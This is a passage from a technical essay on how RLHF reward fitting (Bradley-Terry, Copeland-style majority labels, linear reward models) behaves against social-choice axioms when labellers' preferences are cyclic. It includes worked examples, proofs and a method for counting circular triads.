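|---|---|---|---|---|
| W or X | W | W | X | 2–1 for W |
| W or Y | W | Y | W | 2–1 for W |
| W or Z | Z | W | W | 2–1 for W |

Each labeller prefers exactly one response to W. Suppose each also prefers some other response to that one: labeller 1 prefers X to Z, labeller 2 prefers X to Y, and labeller 3 prefers Y to X. Labeller 1 then prefers W to X, X to Z and Z to W, and the others have similar cycles. For each labeller, every response loses to at least one other, whatever the remaining labels are. No labeller has a first choice, so majority consistency does not apply. But W beats each rival by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner,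 and Condorcet consistency requires it to be ranked first.

The remaining labels determine whether pairwise majority consistency applies. If labeller 1 prefers X to Y, labeller 2 prefers X to Z, and all three prefer Y to Z, the majority preferences form the ranking W > X > Y > Z. The axiom then requires that exact ranking, although no labeller has a favourite. If labellers 2 and 3 both prefer Z to X instead, X, Y and Z form a majority cycle and the axiom requires no particular ranking, but W is still the Condorcet winner.

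No smaller example exists. With one or two labellers, a majority on a pair must include everyone, so a Condorcet winner is everyone's first choice. With three responses, a labeller without a first choice prefers each response to exactly one of the other two. If nobody has a first choice, each response wins exactly half of the total votes across its two contests, so it cannot win a majority in both.

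### Why cycles affect Pareto optimality differently

All three majority axioms contain the phrase "if there is one". They apply only when a majority winner, a Condorcet winner or a majority ranking exists, and can always be satisfied when it does. A cycle in one person's preferences or in the group's can prevent such a winner or ranking from existing, but it cannot make the axiom impossible to satisfy. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore call pairwise majority consistency "vacuous" when the majorities form a cycle.

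Pareto optimality has no such condition, so a cycle of unanimous pairs makes it impossible to satisfy. An axiom that required every majority verdict to hold would likewise be impossible to satisfy when the majorities form a cycle. Such cycles can arise even when every labeller is transitive, so voting theorists had to build an exception into the majority axioms from the start. Pareto optimality did not need an exception because transitive labellers can never produce a unanimous cycle.

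In *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, Heitzig adds the exception. He sees no problem with cyclic individuals if a rule uses only the number of people on each side of a pair, but argues that the Pareto principle assumes at least one person is minimally rational. In his version, a response that everyone likes less than x is unacceptable unless a chain of unanimous preferences leads from it back to x. His principle is about choosing acceptable responses, but it extends to rankings, where a must rank above b if everyone prefers a to b and no such chain leads from b to a. For example, if everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and also prefers D to all three, D must come first and the others may follow in any order. Some ranking always satisfies this version, because the unanimous preferences it requires a ranking to follow cannot form a cycle.

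With complete labels, the original Pareto axiom never conflicts with the majority axioms, in the sense that if some ranking satisfies Pareto optimality, some ranking satisfies all four axioms. When the majority verdicts form a ranking, that ranking agrees with every unanimous pair. When they do not, any Condorcet winner can still be ranked first without contradicting a unanimous pair, because the labellers cannot unanimously prefer another response to it. Even in the four-response example, where Pareto optimality overrides two majorities, it breaches no majority axiom, because none of them requires a ranking to follow an isolated majority verdict.

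### Extending majority consistency

A developer might want an axiom that still gives guidance when many labellers have no first choice. The simplest change is to count only the labellers with a first choice, and to require a response to come first if more than half of them put it first. For transitive labellers, this is the same as ordinary majority consistency.

The amended axiom can conflict with Condorcet consistency. This happens when the group consists of two copies of each of the three labellers in the W, X, Y, Z example and a seventh person who ranks Z > X > Y > W. W still beats each rival by four votes to three, but only the seventh person has a first choice, so the amended axiom puts Z first instead of W. Leaving out people who have no first choice ignores the clear opinions they may have about most pairs.

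Another possibility is to replace each labeller's first choice by their top cycle, which always exists. A developer could then require that if any responses lie in the top cycles of more than half of the labellers, one of these responses must come first. This also reduces to majority consistency for transitive labellers, but it can go badly wrong:

| Number of labellers | Preferences | Top cycle |
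|---|---|---|
| 2 | W over X, X over V, V over W; all three over Z | W, X, V |
| 1 | X > W > V > Z | X |
| 2 | Z > W > X > V | Z |

X lies in three of the five top cycles and every other response lies in only two, so X has to come first. Yet four of the five labellers prefer W to X, and W is the Condorcet winner. Counting membership in a top cycle as support for X ignores that two of X's three supporters prefer W to X.

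A safer extension treats the top cycle as a group, using the mutual majority criterion from voting theory. If more than half of the voters prefer every member of some group of responses to every response outside it, a member of the group must come first. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) places this criterion in a family that varies the size of the group and the share of voters required. The criterion does not depend on how voters order the members of the group, so it applies equally when their preferences within the group are cyclic. In the table, three of the five labellers prefer W, X and V to Z, so one of these three must come first, and ranking W first satisfies the criterion.

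Some response always satisfies this criterion, even if every labeller is cyclic. Any two majorities share at least one person. If one majority supported a group containing W but not X, and another supported a group containing X but not W, that person would prefer both W to X and X to W, which is impossible. The groups with majority support must therefore lie one inside another, and any member of the smallest group satisfies the criterion. The criterion cannot exclude a Condorcet winner, because every response outside such a group loses to every response inside it. The Copeland score also satisfies the criterion without assuming transitivity, because each member of the group beats every outsider and outsiders can beat only other outsiders, so every member has a higher score than every outsider.

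None of this helps much in the four-response example. Labeller 1's first choice is A. Labellers 2 and 3 prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so their top cycle contains all four responses and the mutual majority criterion excludes nothing. There is no majority winner, no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking. Even D > C > B > A, which reverses all four unanimous pairs, satisfies every majority axiom. Only the version that ignores labellers without a first choice picks a winner, and it puts A first because of labeller 1 alone, however many people share the preferences of labellers 2 and 3.

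## What reward fitting does with cyclic labels

Reward fitting gives every response a number for any set of labels, so it returns a ranking even where none of the majority axioms constrains the ranking. In the four-response example, it puts B first, although all three labellers prefer A to B and the ranking A > B > C > D would satisfy Pareto optimality.

To isolate the effect of cycles, this section assumes that each response can receive any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from the text of a response and are less flexible, which can cause violations even when every labeller is transitive.

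### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda score

Write N(y, z) for the number of labels that prefer y to z, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) for the Bradley-Terry chance that a response wins when its reward is x higher. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any single reward makes no difference. Raising r(y) slightly reduces the loss on each label that y won against z, at a rate of 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)), and increases the loss on each label that y lost to z, at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)). These effects cancel when, for every response y,

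Σ over z of N(y, z) = Σ over z of [N(y, z) + N(z, y)] · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the number of comparisons y won, and the right side is the number the fitted rewards predict it would win. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same condition for sports teams, where each team's expected wins must equal its observed wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on such models in the 1920s.

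Now suppose that every pair has the same number of labels, m. The left side is then the Borda score of y. Add m/2 to both sides, which is the number of wins the model would predict for y in m comparisons with itself. The condition becomes

Borda(y) + m/2 = F(r(y)), where F(t) = m · Σ over all responses z of σ(t − r(z)).

Because F is the same increasing function of t for every response, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This argument fails if some pairs have more labels than others, because a response can then collect many wins just by appearing in many comparisons.

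Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for RLHF. They study data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. They give each hidden context its own utility function, so preferences within one context are transitive. But their proof uses only the proportion of labels on each side of a pair, so the result also holds for cyclic labellers.

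If the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, each response has one win and one loss, so the fitted rewards are all equal. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains why no rewards can reproduce a cycle. If the winner of each pair gets two thirds of the votes, an exact fit would require each winner's reward to exceed the loser's by log 2, about 0.69. These three differences would add up to about 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

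Every option in the cycle gets the same fitted reward, whether two thirds of the labellers or all of them prefer each option to the next. The rewards are also equal if the labellers split evenly on every pair. A developer who looks only at the rewards can't tell unanimous cyclic preferences from indifference.

### When the loss has no minimum

The derivation assumes that some finite rewards minimise the loss, but none do when the labels are perfectly consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks A > B > C, and we give A, B and C the rewards t, 0 and −t. The loss is 0.75 at t = 1 and 0.013 at t = 5, and it keeps falling as t grows.

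The mathematician Lester Ford found the exact condition in 1957. In Butler and Whelan's wording, finite estimates exist only if we cannot divide the teams into two groups where one group won every game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each response it has beaten at least once. Finite rewards exist if we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. Consistent labels from a single person never meet this condition, because no arrow leads to the top response. The rewards are finite only if some labels conflict, either because of a cycle or because labellers disagree.

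A small penalty on large rewards solves the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues add (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the loss, with λ greater than zero, and show that exactly one set of rewards then minimises it. The condition for the minimum becomes

Borda(y) + m/2 = F(r(y)) + λ · r(y).

The right side still increases with r(y), so the rewards follow the Borda order whatever the value of λ. For the labeller who ranks A > B > C, λ = 0.1 gives rewards of about 1.8, 0 and −1.8, and λ = 0.01 gives about 3.4, 0 and −3.4.

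Without a penalty, the same order appears as the loss approaches its lower limit. If one group of responses won every comparison with the rest, the reward gap between the two groups grows without bound, and the rewards within each group settle as if the developer had fitted each group separately. Every response in the winning group also has a higher Borda score than any response outside it, so the order in the limit matches the Borda order.

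### Majority labels and the Copeland score

Xiao and colleagues propose Copeland RLHF, which makes a small change to the loss. For each pair, the developer keeps a single label for the response that most labellers preferred, instead of adding up all the labels. This makes m = 1, and the number of comparisons that y won becomes the number of opponents it beats by majority. The new rewards therefore follow the Copeland score, by the derivation above. The method matches the majority-vote preprocessing that some developers already use.

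In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colours red > green > blue, and three rank them blue > red > green. Red has a Borda score of 7, blue 6 and green 2, so ordinary fitting puts red first although most people put blue first. With majority labels, blue comes first because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

The change works as described only if no pair is tied. With an even number of labellers, an evenly split pair gets no label under the new loss, so the pairs no longer have equal numbers of labels. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume an odd number of labellers or break ties arbitrarily.

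They prove that the modified method satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when every labeller supplies a complete ranking. Of these, ordinary fitting guarantees only Pareto optimality. Only the modified method's proof of Pareto optimality requires labellers to be transitive. The three majority guarantees also hold for cyclic labellers, because a Condorcet winner still has the highest possible Copeland score. If the majority verdicts form a ranking of k responses, the scores from top to bottom are k − 1, k − 2 and so on down to zero, which reproduces that ranking.

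### The step that needs transitive labellers

Suppose that everyone prefers y to y′, and take any third response z. The usual proof for both scores relies on this step:

If a labeller prefers y′ to z, they also prefer y to z.

A transitive labeller who prefers y to y′ and y′ to z must prefer y to z, so the step is valid for them. Each labeller therefore gives y at least as many wins against third responses as they give y′. All n labellers also prefer y to y′ directly, so Borda(y) is at least n points higher than Borda(y′).

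For the Copeland score, the step means that y beats any third response that y′ beats. Xiao and colleagues conclude that y′ never ranks above y. This conclusion allows a tie, but their definition of Pareto optimality requires y to rank higher. The stricter result holds because y also beats y′ itself, so y's Copeland score is at least one point higher.

A cyclic labeller can prefer y to y′, y′ to z, and z to y. This labeller gives y′ a win against z but gives y none, which cancels y's win in the direct comparison. To count the effect, let bᵢ be the number of responses z for which labeller i prefers y to z and z to y′, and let cᵢ be the number for which the labeller prefers y′ to z and z to y. Then

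Borda(y) − Borda(y′) = Σ over labellers i of (1 + bᵢ − cᵢ).

cᵢ is the number of three-response cycles that include labeller i's preference for y over y′, so it is zero for a transitive labeller. A labeller with two such cycles and no response between y and y′ reduces y's lead by one point, even though they prefer y.

With three responses, there is only one possible z, so no labeller can reduce the lead. The Borda score puts y strictly above y′ unless all labellers share the same cycle, in which case no ranking satisfies Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy note that finite Bradley-Terry rewards satisfy Pareto optimality for three responses under complete labelling if the rewards can take any values. They assume transitive voters, but by this argument one labeller without the cycle is enough. An avoidable violation by the Borda score therefore requires at least four responses.

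The Copeland score can fail to satisfy Pareto optimality with three labellers. Suppose one labeller ranks A > B > C and the other two prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda scores are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, which gives the only ranking that satisfies Pareto optimality. The majority verdicts form a cycle, so each response has a Copeland score of 1 and majority labels produce equal rewards. Majority labels don't record that all three labellers preferred A to B and B to C.

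### Both scores put B above A

In the four-response example, labeller 1 ranks A > B > C > D, and labellers 2 and 3 differ only in preferring C and D to A. The labels link all four responses in a cycle, so both versions of the loss have a finite minimum without a penalty. Setting the reward of A to zero gives these results:

| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward, all labels | Copeland score | Fitted reward, majority labels |
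|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.37 | 2 | 1.10 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 |
| D | 2 | −1.14 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods rank B above A. With all labels, B alone has the highest reward, so a developer who picks the top response picks one that everyone considers worse than A. This violates even the weaker requirement of never picking a dominated response.

A wins all three direct comparisons with B. Against C and D, however, B wins all six comparisons and A wins only two, so B finishes with six wins to A's five. Labeller 1 gives A one more win than B, while labellers 2 and 3 each give B one more win than A, because each has two cycles that include A over B.

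The same calculation works for larger groups. If t labellers have labeller 1's preferences and c have those of labellers 2 and 3, A's lead over B is t − c, so ordinary fitting puts B above A when the cyclic labellers outnumber the transitive ones. The majority labels change at the same point, because they match the transitive labellers' ranking whenever those labellers are the majority.

Ordinary fitting favours B only slightly. The lowest possible loss is about 10.88. With A barely above B, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 10.98, compared with 12.48 if all four responses have equal rewards. Satisfying the axiom would therefore barely worsen the fit, but the loss gives no special weight to a unanimous preference.

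Adding enough labels for A over B would change the result. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that adding a label for A over B cannot lower A's fitted reward relative to any other response, provided that finite rewards fit the data both before and after. This property, which they call monotonicity, does not require transitive labels. In the example, one more label for A over B would bring A level with B, and two would put A ahead. Under complete labelling, though, each labeller has already judged the pair once, so there are no more labels to add.

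Fitting to majority labels makes the problem worse. The fitted rewards give B a 75% chance of beating A, up from 59% with all labels. They also tie B with C, although everyone prefers B to C. Fitting to majority labels therefore fails on two of the four unanimous pairs, compared with one when all labels are used.

Later training can magnify these gaps. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised version of the reinforcement learning step, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β · r(y)) and then rescales the results. β controls how strongly training favours high rewards. At β = 10, the reward gap of 0.37 makes B about 39 times more likely relative to A than it was before training. With majority labels, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

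### One label per pair

In a 2025 preprint, Xiao and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates most of the axioms in theory. Their explanation assumes that each pair has exactly one label and allows a single labeller's comparisons to be cyclic.

Under this assumption, they prove that ordinary reward fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. With one label per pair, that label is the majority preference, so the Borda and Copeland scores are the same. A response that wins all its comparisons has the highest score, and if the labels fit a ranking, the scores follow the same order.

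The published proof needs the penalty on rewards. It starts from the condition for a minimum of the loss, but the loss has no finite minimum if the labels form a ranking or if there is a Condorcet winner, because that response has never lost a comparison. The proof therefore covers none of the cases in which the two axioms require something. The theorem is correct with a penalty, or with the limiting order described above.

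According to a companion proposition, fitting fails Pareto optimality and majority consistency under the same assumption. But according to the appendix, neither axiom is well defined for cyclic labels. If "first choice" is read strictly, fitting never violates majority consistency here.

Xiao and colleagues use the three-label cycle as their counterexample for Pareto optimality, but no ranking of those responses could satisfy the axiom as they define it. If the labels contain no cycle, they form a ranking, and reward fitting reproduces it. With one label per pair, reward fitting therefore satisfies their version of Pareto optimality whenever any method can. The proposition describes a limit on all rankings and gives no reason to prefer another method. In the four-response example, by contrast, a satisfactory ranking exists and reward fitting does not produce it.

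Xiao and colleagues cite the InstructGPT data collection procedure, which doesn't fit their assumption well either. Its labellers ranked whole lists of responses. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the theorem implies only that fitting recovers that person's ranking. If several people rank the same responses, pairs have more than one label, and the assumption fails. Prompts with only two responses fit the assumption, but then the theorem implies only that the preferred response gets the higher reward. It implies more when a prompt has at least three responses and labellers judge the pairs separately.

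Even then, the theorem concerns the labels the developer happened to collect. Dong and colleagues summarise it by saying that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. One label does not show what most people prefer, so the theorem does not imply that RLHF finds the response most people prefer.

The five people who ranked colours illustrate the gap. Suppose the developer asks one of them, chosen at random and independently for each pair, to label that pair. Everyone prefers red to green, so red always wins that label. Blue beats red with probability 3/5, and also beats green with probability 3/5. The possible outcomes are:

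| Labels collected | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue and green | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| Blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue | 24% | All equal |

Fitting satisfies Condorcet consistency for every set of labels in the table. But red comes first more often than blue, even though three of the five people rank blue first, so blue beats both other colours by majority. On average, red wins 1.4 labels per set, blue 1.2 and green 0.4. These averages are the colours' Borda scores divided by five, so collecting one label per pair gives a noisy estimate of the group's Borda scores, even though the Borda and Copeland scores coincide in each set of labels. If one randomly chosen person judged all three pairs instead, blue would come first 60% of the time.

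Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and the majority axioms "largely incidental" and attribute it to developers paying for only one label per pair. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several. In the colour example, asking all five people and keeping the majority verdicts would put blue first every time. In the four-response example, the same procedure would still put B above A.

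## Failures that occur even with consistent labellers

In the four-response example, reward fitting puts B above A because two of the labellers have cycles. But a reward model whose reward function is too limited to express every ranking can also reverse a unanimous preference, even when every labeller is transitive. So a violated axiom is not by itself evidence that the labellers were inconsistent.

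### Rewards that share parameters

So far, each response could receive any reward. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues point out, one function scores every response to every prompt, so adjusting its parameters to change one score also changes others.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest version of this, which they call linear social choice. Each response c has a feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers that describe it, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

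r(c) = θ₁x_c1 + θ₂x_c2 + … + θ_d x_cd.

Training chooses only the weights θ, as when developers build a reward model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, freezing the rest, and training a single linear layer on its output.

Such a function cannot produce every ranking. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three responses have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other, so only two of the six rankings are possible. They also show that a function with d features can rank up to d + 1 responses in any order, barring special coincidences among the features. A single prompt usually has far fewer responses than the model has features, so the limit matters mainly because the same weights have to rank the responses to many prompts.

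Ge and colleagues assume that each labeller ranks responses by their own linear reward. No labeller's preferences can therefore be cyclic, and the model could reproduce any one labeller's ranking exactly.

### How a fit reverses a unanimous preference

The following example adapts a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy. Each of four responses has two features, a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Labellers 1 and 2 care only about helpfulness, and labeller 3 cares only about harmlessness.

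| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | −60 | 0.85 |
| F | 20 | −20 | 0.37 |
| G | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Labellers 1 and 2 rank E > F > G > H, and labeller 3 ranks G > H > F > E. All three prefer G to H, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts H above G. The fitted weights are about −0.006 for helpfulness and −0.025 for harmlessness, so the model penalises both qualities the labellers want.

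The reason lies in the five pairs on which the labellers disagree. Each splits two to one, and the loss on such a pair is lowest when the winner's reward is about 0.69 higher than the loser's. G and H have almost the same features, so they must get almost the same reward. Since E beats F by the same margin as F beats H, the loss favours putting F's reward near the midpoint of H's and E's. F's reward can be at most a third of the way from H's to E's unless both weights are negative, and negative weights move it to 43% of the way.

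This gets the pair G and H wrong, but the mistake adds little to the loss. The two responses differ by only one point on each feature, so their rewards are 0.03 apart. Forcing G and H to have equal rewards would raise the total loss by about 0.03, or 0.3%.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the fitted weights to a limited budget. When labellers disagree, a large reward gap increases the loss whichever response it favours, so the weights stay small. Comparisons that occur often, or whose responses have very different features, most influence how the fit uses those weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence.

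If each response could have any reward, the fitted rewards would rank the responses by their Borda scores, which are 6 for E, 5 for F, 5 for G and 2 for H. G would then rank above H, as Pareto optimality requires, so the Pareto violation is due to the linear model. F and G would tie, although a majority prefers F, so pairwise majority consistency would fail even without the linear model.

When fitted rewards reverse a unanimous preference, a developer with complete labels can test for the cause by refitting with a separate reward for each response. If all labellers are transitive, this fit never reverses a unanimous preference, so if the reversal remains, at least one labeller must be cyclic. If the reversal disappears, the restriction on rewards contributed to it, though the labellers may still be cyclic.

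### Every convex loss can fail

Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency under any loss that is strictly convex, or that is convex and never decreases as the reward gap moves in the wrong direction. The theorem excludes only losses that are at their minimum when all rewards are equal. It covers the Bradley-Terry loss and two other standard choices, the hinge and exponential losses.

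Their proof starts with three responses, a, b and c, which two groups of labellers rank in opposite orders, and adds a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers the copy c′ to c, but when the copies are close enough to the originals, the fit ranks c above c′.

Nasipuri and colleagues report that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect value of θ. The proof uses the weights (1, 1) to show that a linear reward can produce the larger group's ranking, which places c′ above c. The features of c are (0, 0) and those of c′ are (−ε, δε), where ε is small and positive and δ is between 0 and 1. The weights (1, 1) therefore give c′ a negative reward and put it below c. The weights (1, 2/δ) give the right ranking, and the theorem stands.

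Ge and colleagues also consider a rule that does not use a convex loss. Among the rankings that a linear reward can produce, it picks the one that contradicts the fewest labels. This rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Their counterexample to Pareto optimality has 20 responses and six transitive labellers.

### Majority verdicts do not contain enough information

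Fitting a linear reward to one majority label per pair also fails. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can satisfy Pareto optimality, although this method satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But if each response can have any reward, majority labels guarantee both axioms for transitive labellers.

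The proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight of them have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and zero on the rest. The ninth, c*, has the value 1/5 on all four. No choice of weights can rank c* first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

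Now suppose that c* beats each of the others by majority. Any linear rule has to rank some response above c*. For each response it could rank there, Ge and colleagues construct a profile of five labellers who all prefer c* to that response. The majority verdicts are the same in every profile, so a rule that uses only those verdicts cannot distinguish the profiles and violates Pareto optimality in at least one of them.

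The same example shows that no linear rule always satisfies Condorcet consistency, because c* is a Condorcet winner that no linear reward ranks first. Ge and colleagues give another example in which the majority verdicts form a complete ranking that no linear reward can produce. They therefore apply pairwise majority consistency only when a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. Majority consistency needs no such exception, because a majority winner comes first in some labeller's ranking, which a linear reward can produce.

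The proposed solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It is restricted to linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it puts the one with the highest Copeland score first, then fills each later place in the same way. The impossibility result does not apply to this rule because it uses unanimous preferences as well as majority verdicts. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency, and a winning response never loses because a labeller moves it up in their ranking.

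In the four-response example, the rule returns A > B > C > D, provided that the features can express that ranking.

### More flexible models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both axioms, even with three labellers, two features and linear preferences. Their counterexample for degree k needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

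They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable upper limit. This result covers only Pareto optimality. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

In these theorems, the model is fixed first, and a dataset is then constructed to make it fail. For any one set of responses with distinct features, a sufficiently flexible model can assign each response any reward, which eliminates the Pareto violations that occur with transitive labellers. But for any fixed degree or width, some dataset still produces a violation.

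Flexibility also has a drawback, according to Dong and colleagues. A model with coarse features may treat two responses as identical, which hides disagreements about them. Richer features distinguish the responses and can reveal cycles in the group's preferences that no numerical reward can fit, even if each labeller has consistent underlying scores. In their experiments, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

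Hollender and Kraiczy also find that better data can help. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. If these differences cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley-Terry, provided that at least two labellers have different preferences. The guarantee also covers pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

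With such even data, each labeller's part of the loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely their direction matches that of the labeller's own weights. If the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, would bring them closer in direction to every labeller's weights. This would lower every labeller's part of the loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

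Hollender and Kraiczy show with a counterexample that covering all directions evenly isn't sufficient if the lengths of the feature differences vary. The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with E, F, G and H, this alone changes the fitted ranking to E > F > G > H, which satisfies both axioms. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

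Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these ideal conditions. Suppose 51% of labellers care only about one feature and 49% only about another. The axiom requires the reward to follow the 51% exactly, but the fitted reward gives weight to both features. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, since moving 2% of the labellers from one group to the other would reverse the required answer. They suggest that a compromise may be better in many applications.

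### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and comparisons as they are and relax the reward instead. They add a correction ε_c to the linear reward of each response c, and use a linear program to find the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms:

minimise Σ |ε_c| subject to r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every required pair (a, b),

where r includes the corrections, η is a small positive margin, and each weight lies between −1 and 1.

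The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so a developer must score new responses with the linear part alone, which can still violate the axioms. Small corrections do not guarantee that the linear part gets many pairs right. In one of the paper's examples, the program chooses a weight that reverses four of six preferences, although a weight of the opposite sign would reverse only two. The paper's second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each required pair that it gets wrong or separates by less than the margin.

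They tested the linear part on the Habermas Machine deliberation dataset from Google DeepMind, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total. The table compares an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit with the second program:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: program | All required pairs reversed: Bradley-Terry | All required pairs reversed: program |
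|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 23.91% | 20.60% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |

With all 768 features, the program reduces violations from 17.51% to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues call this a 16.12% reduction, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 92%. With 150 to 500 features, however, the ordinary fit reverses fewer unanimous pairs than the program does.

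The participants submitted rankings, so individual cycles cannot explain these reversals. The share of reversed unanimous pairs falls as the number of features grows, as we would expect if the limits of the linear reward were responsible. The comparison between the methods is less conclusive. Nasipuri and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry weights between −1 and 1 and limited the fitting to 100 iterations, either of which could have worsened the Bradley-Terry results. They also counted violations on the same comparisons used for fitting, so the results do not show how well either method ranks new responses.

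When majority verdicts form a cycle, the program cannot require all of them, so Nasipuri and colleagues delete some. They order the responses by how many opponents beat them, fewest first, and delete each verdict that contradicts this order. They prove that this never deletes a unanimous preference, but the proof assumes that every labeller's preferences are transitive.

No method can succeed if the unanimous preferences form a cycle, but with cyclic labellers the paper's method can also fail when they do not. In the four-response example, only A beats B, while both C and D beat A. B therefore comes before A in the order, and the procedure deletes the unanimous preference for A over B. If the program restores all unanimous pairs, as the definition in the main text requires, the program has no solution because the constraints A over B, B over C and C over A contradict each other. The version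 in the appendix does not restore them, so nothing prevents B from ranking above A. A developer could avoid this by starting from a ranking that respects every unanimous preference and deleting only the verdicts that contradict it. In this example, deleting C over A and D over A leaves A > B > C > D.

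## How often people's comparisons form cycles

In the four-response example, cyclic labels make reward fitting reverse a unanimous preference. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people give such labels. Psychologists have tested people for cyclic preferences since at least the 1950s, mostly with choices between gambles, and still disagree about the results. There is hardly any direct evidence on how often people's labels on AI responses form cycles.

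### Counting one person's cycles

A circular triad is a set of three options that a person's choices arrange in a cycle. We can count these triads from the number of comparisons each option won. In a triple without a cycle, one option beats the other two, whereas in a circular triad each option beats exactly one. An option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting all such triples from the total leaves the number of circular triads among n options:

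T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ over options of s(s − 1)/2.

T can be at most n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used this maximum to define a coefficient of consistence:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

It equals 1 for a person with no cycles and 0 for a person with as many as possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend it as a cheap check because it needs no correct answers and no extra comparisons. In the four-response example, it gives these values:

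| Labeller | Wins for A, B, C, D | Circular triads | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Labellers 2 and 3 have as many circular triads as four responses allow, yet reversing one label, A over B, would give them both the ranking B > C > D > A. The coefficient counts circular triads, and one label can belong to many of them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with 102 shapes, numbered 0 to 101, that a person prefers in numerical order except for one reversed pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one circular triad, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100.

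The coefficient should also be compared with the average score from random choices, which depends on the number of responses. If a labeller tosses a coin for every pair, each triple is circular with probability 1/4, so the coefficient averages 0.75 for three responses, 0.5 for four and 0.3 for nine. A score of 0.5 is therefore what guessing would average with four responses, but well above that average with nine.

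With so few responses, one prompt reveals little about a labeller, because even labels chosen by coin toss are often transitive (75% of the time for three responses and 37.5% for four). The standard chi-square test works only for more than four items and may be inaccurate for fewer than eight, according to R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, the manual page for a program that computes the coefficient. A developer can combine several prompts instead. A labeller who guesses has less than a 5% chance of avoiding cycles across 11 prompts with three responses each (33 labels) or four prompts with four responses each (24 labels).

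Labellers need not judge every pair. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if the developer chooses pairs at random, the share of circular triads among fully judged triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. But if a labeller judges each pair among nine responses with probability 1/2, only about 10 of the 84 triples will be fully judged on average.

### Tversky's experiments

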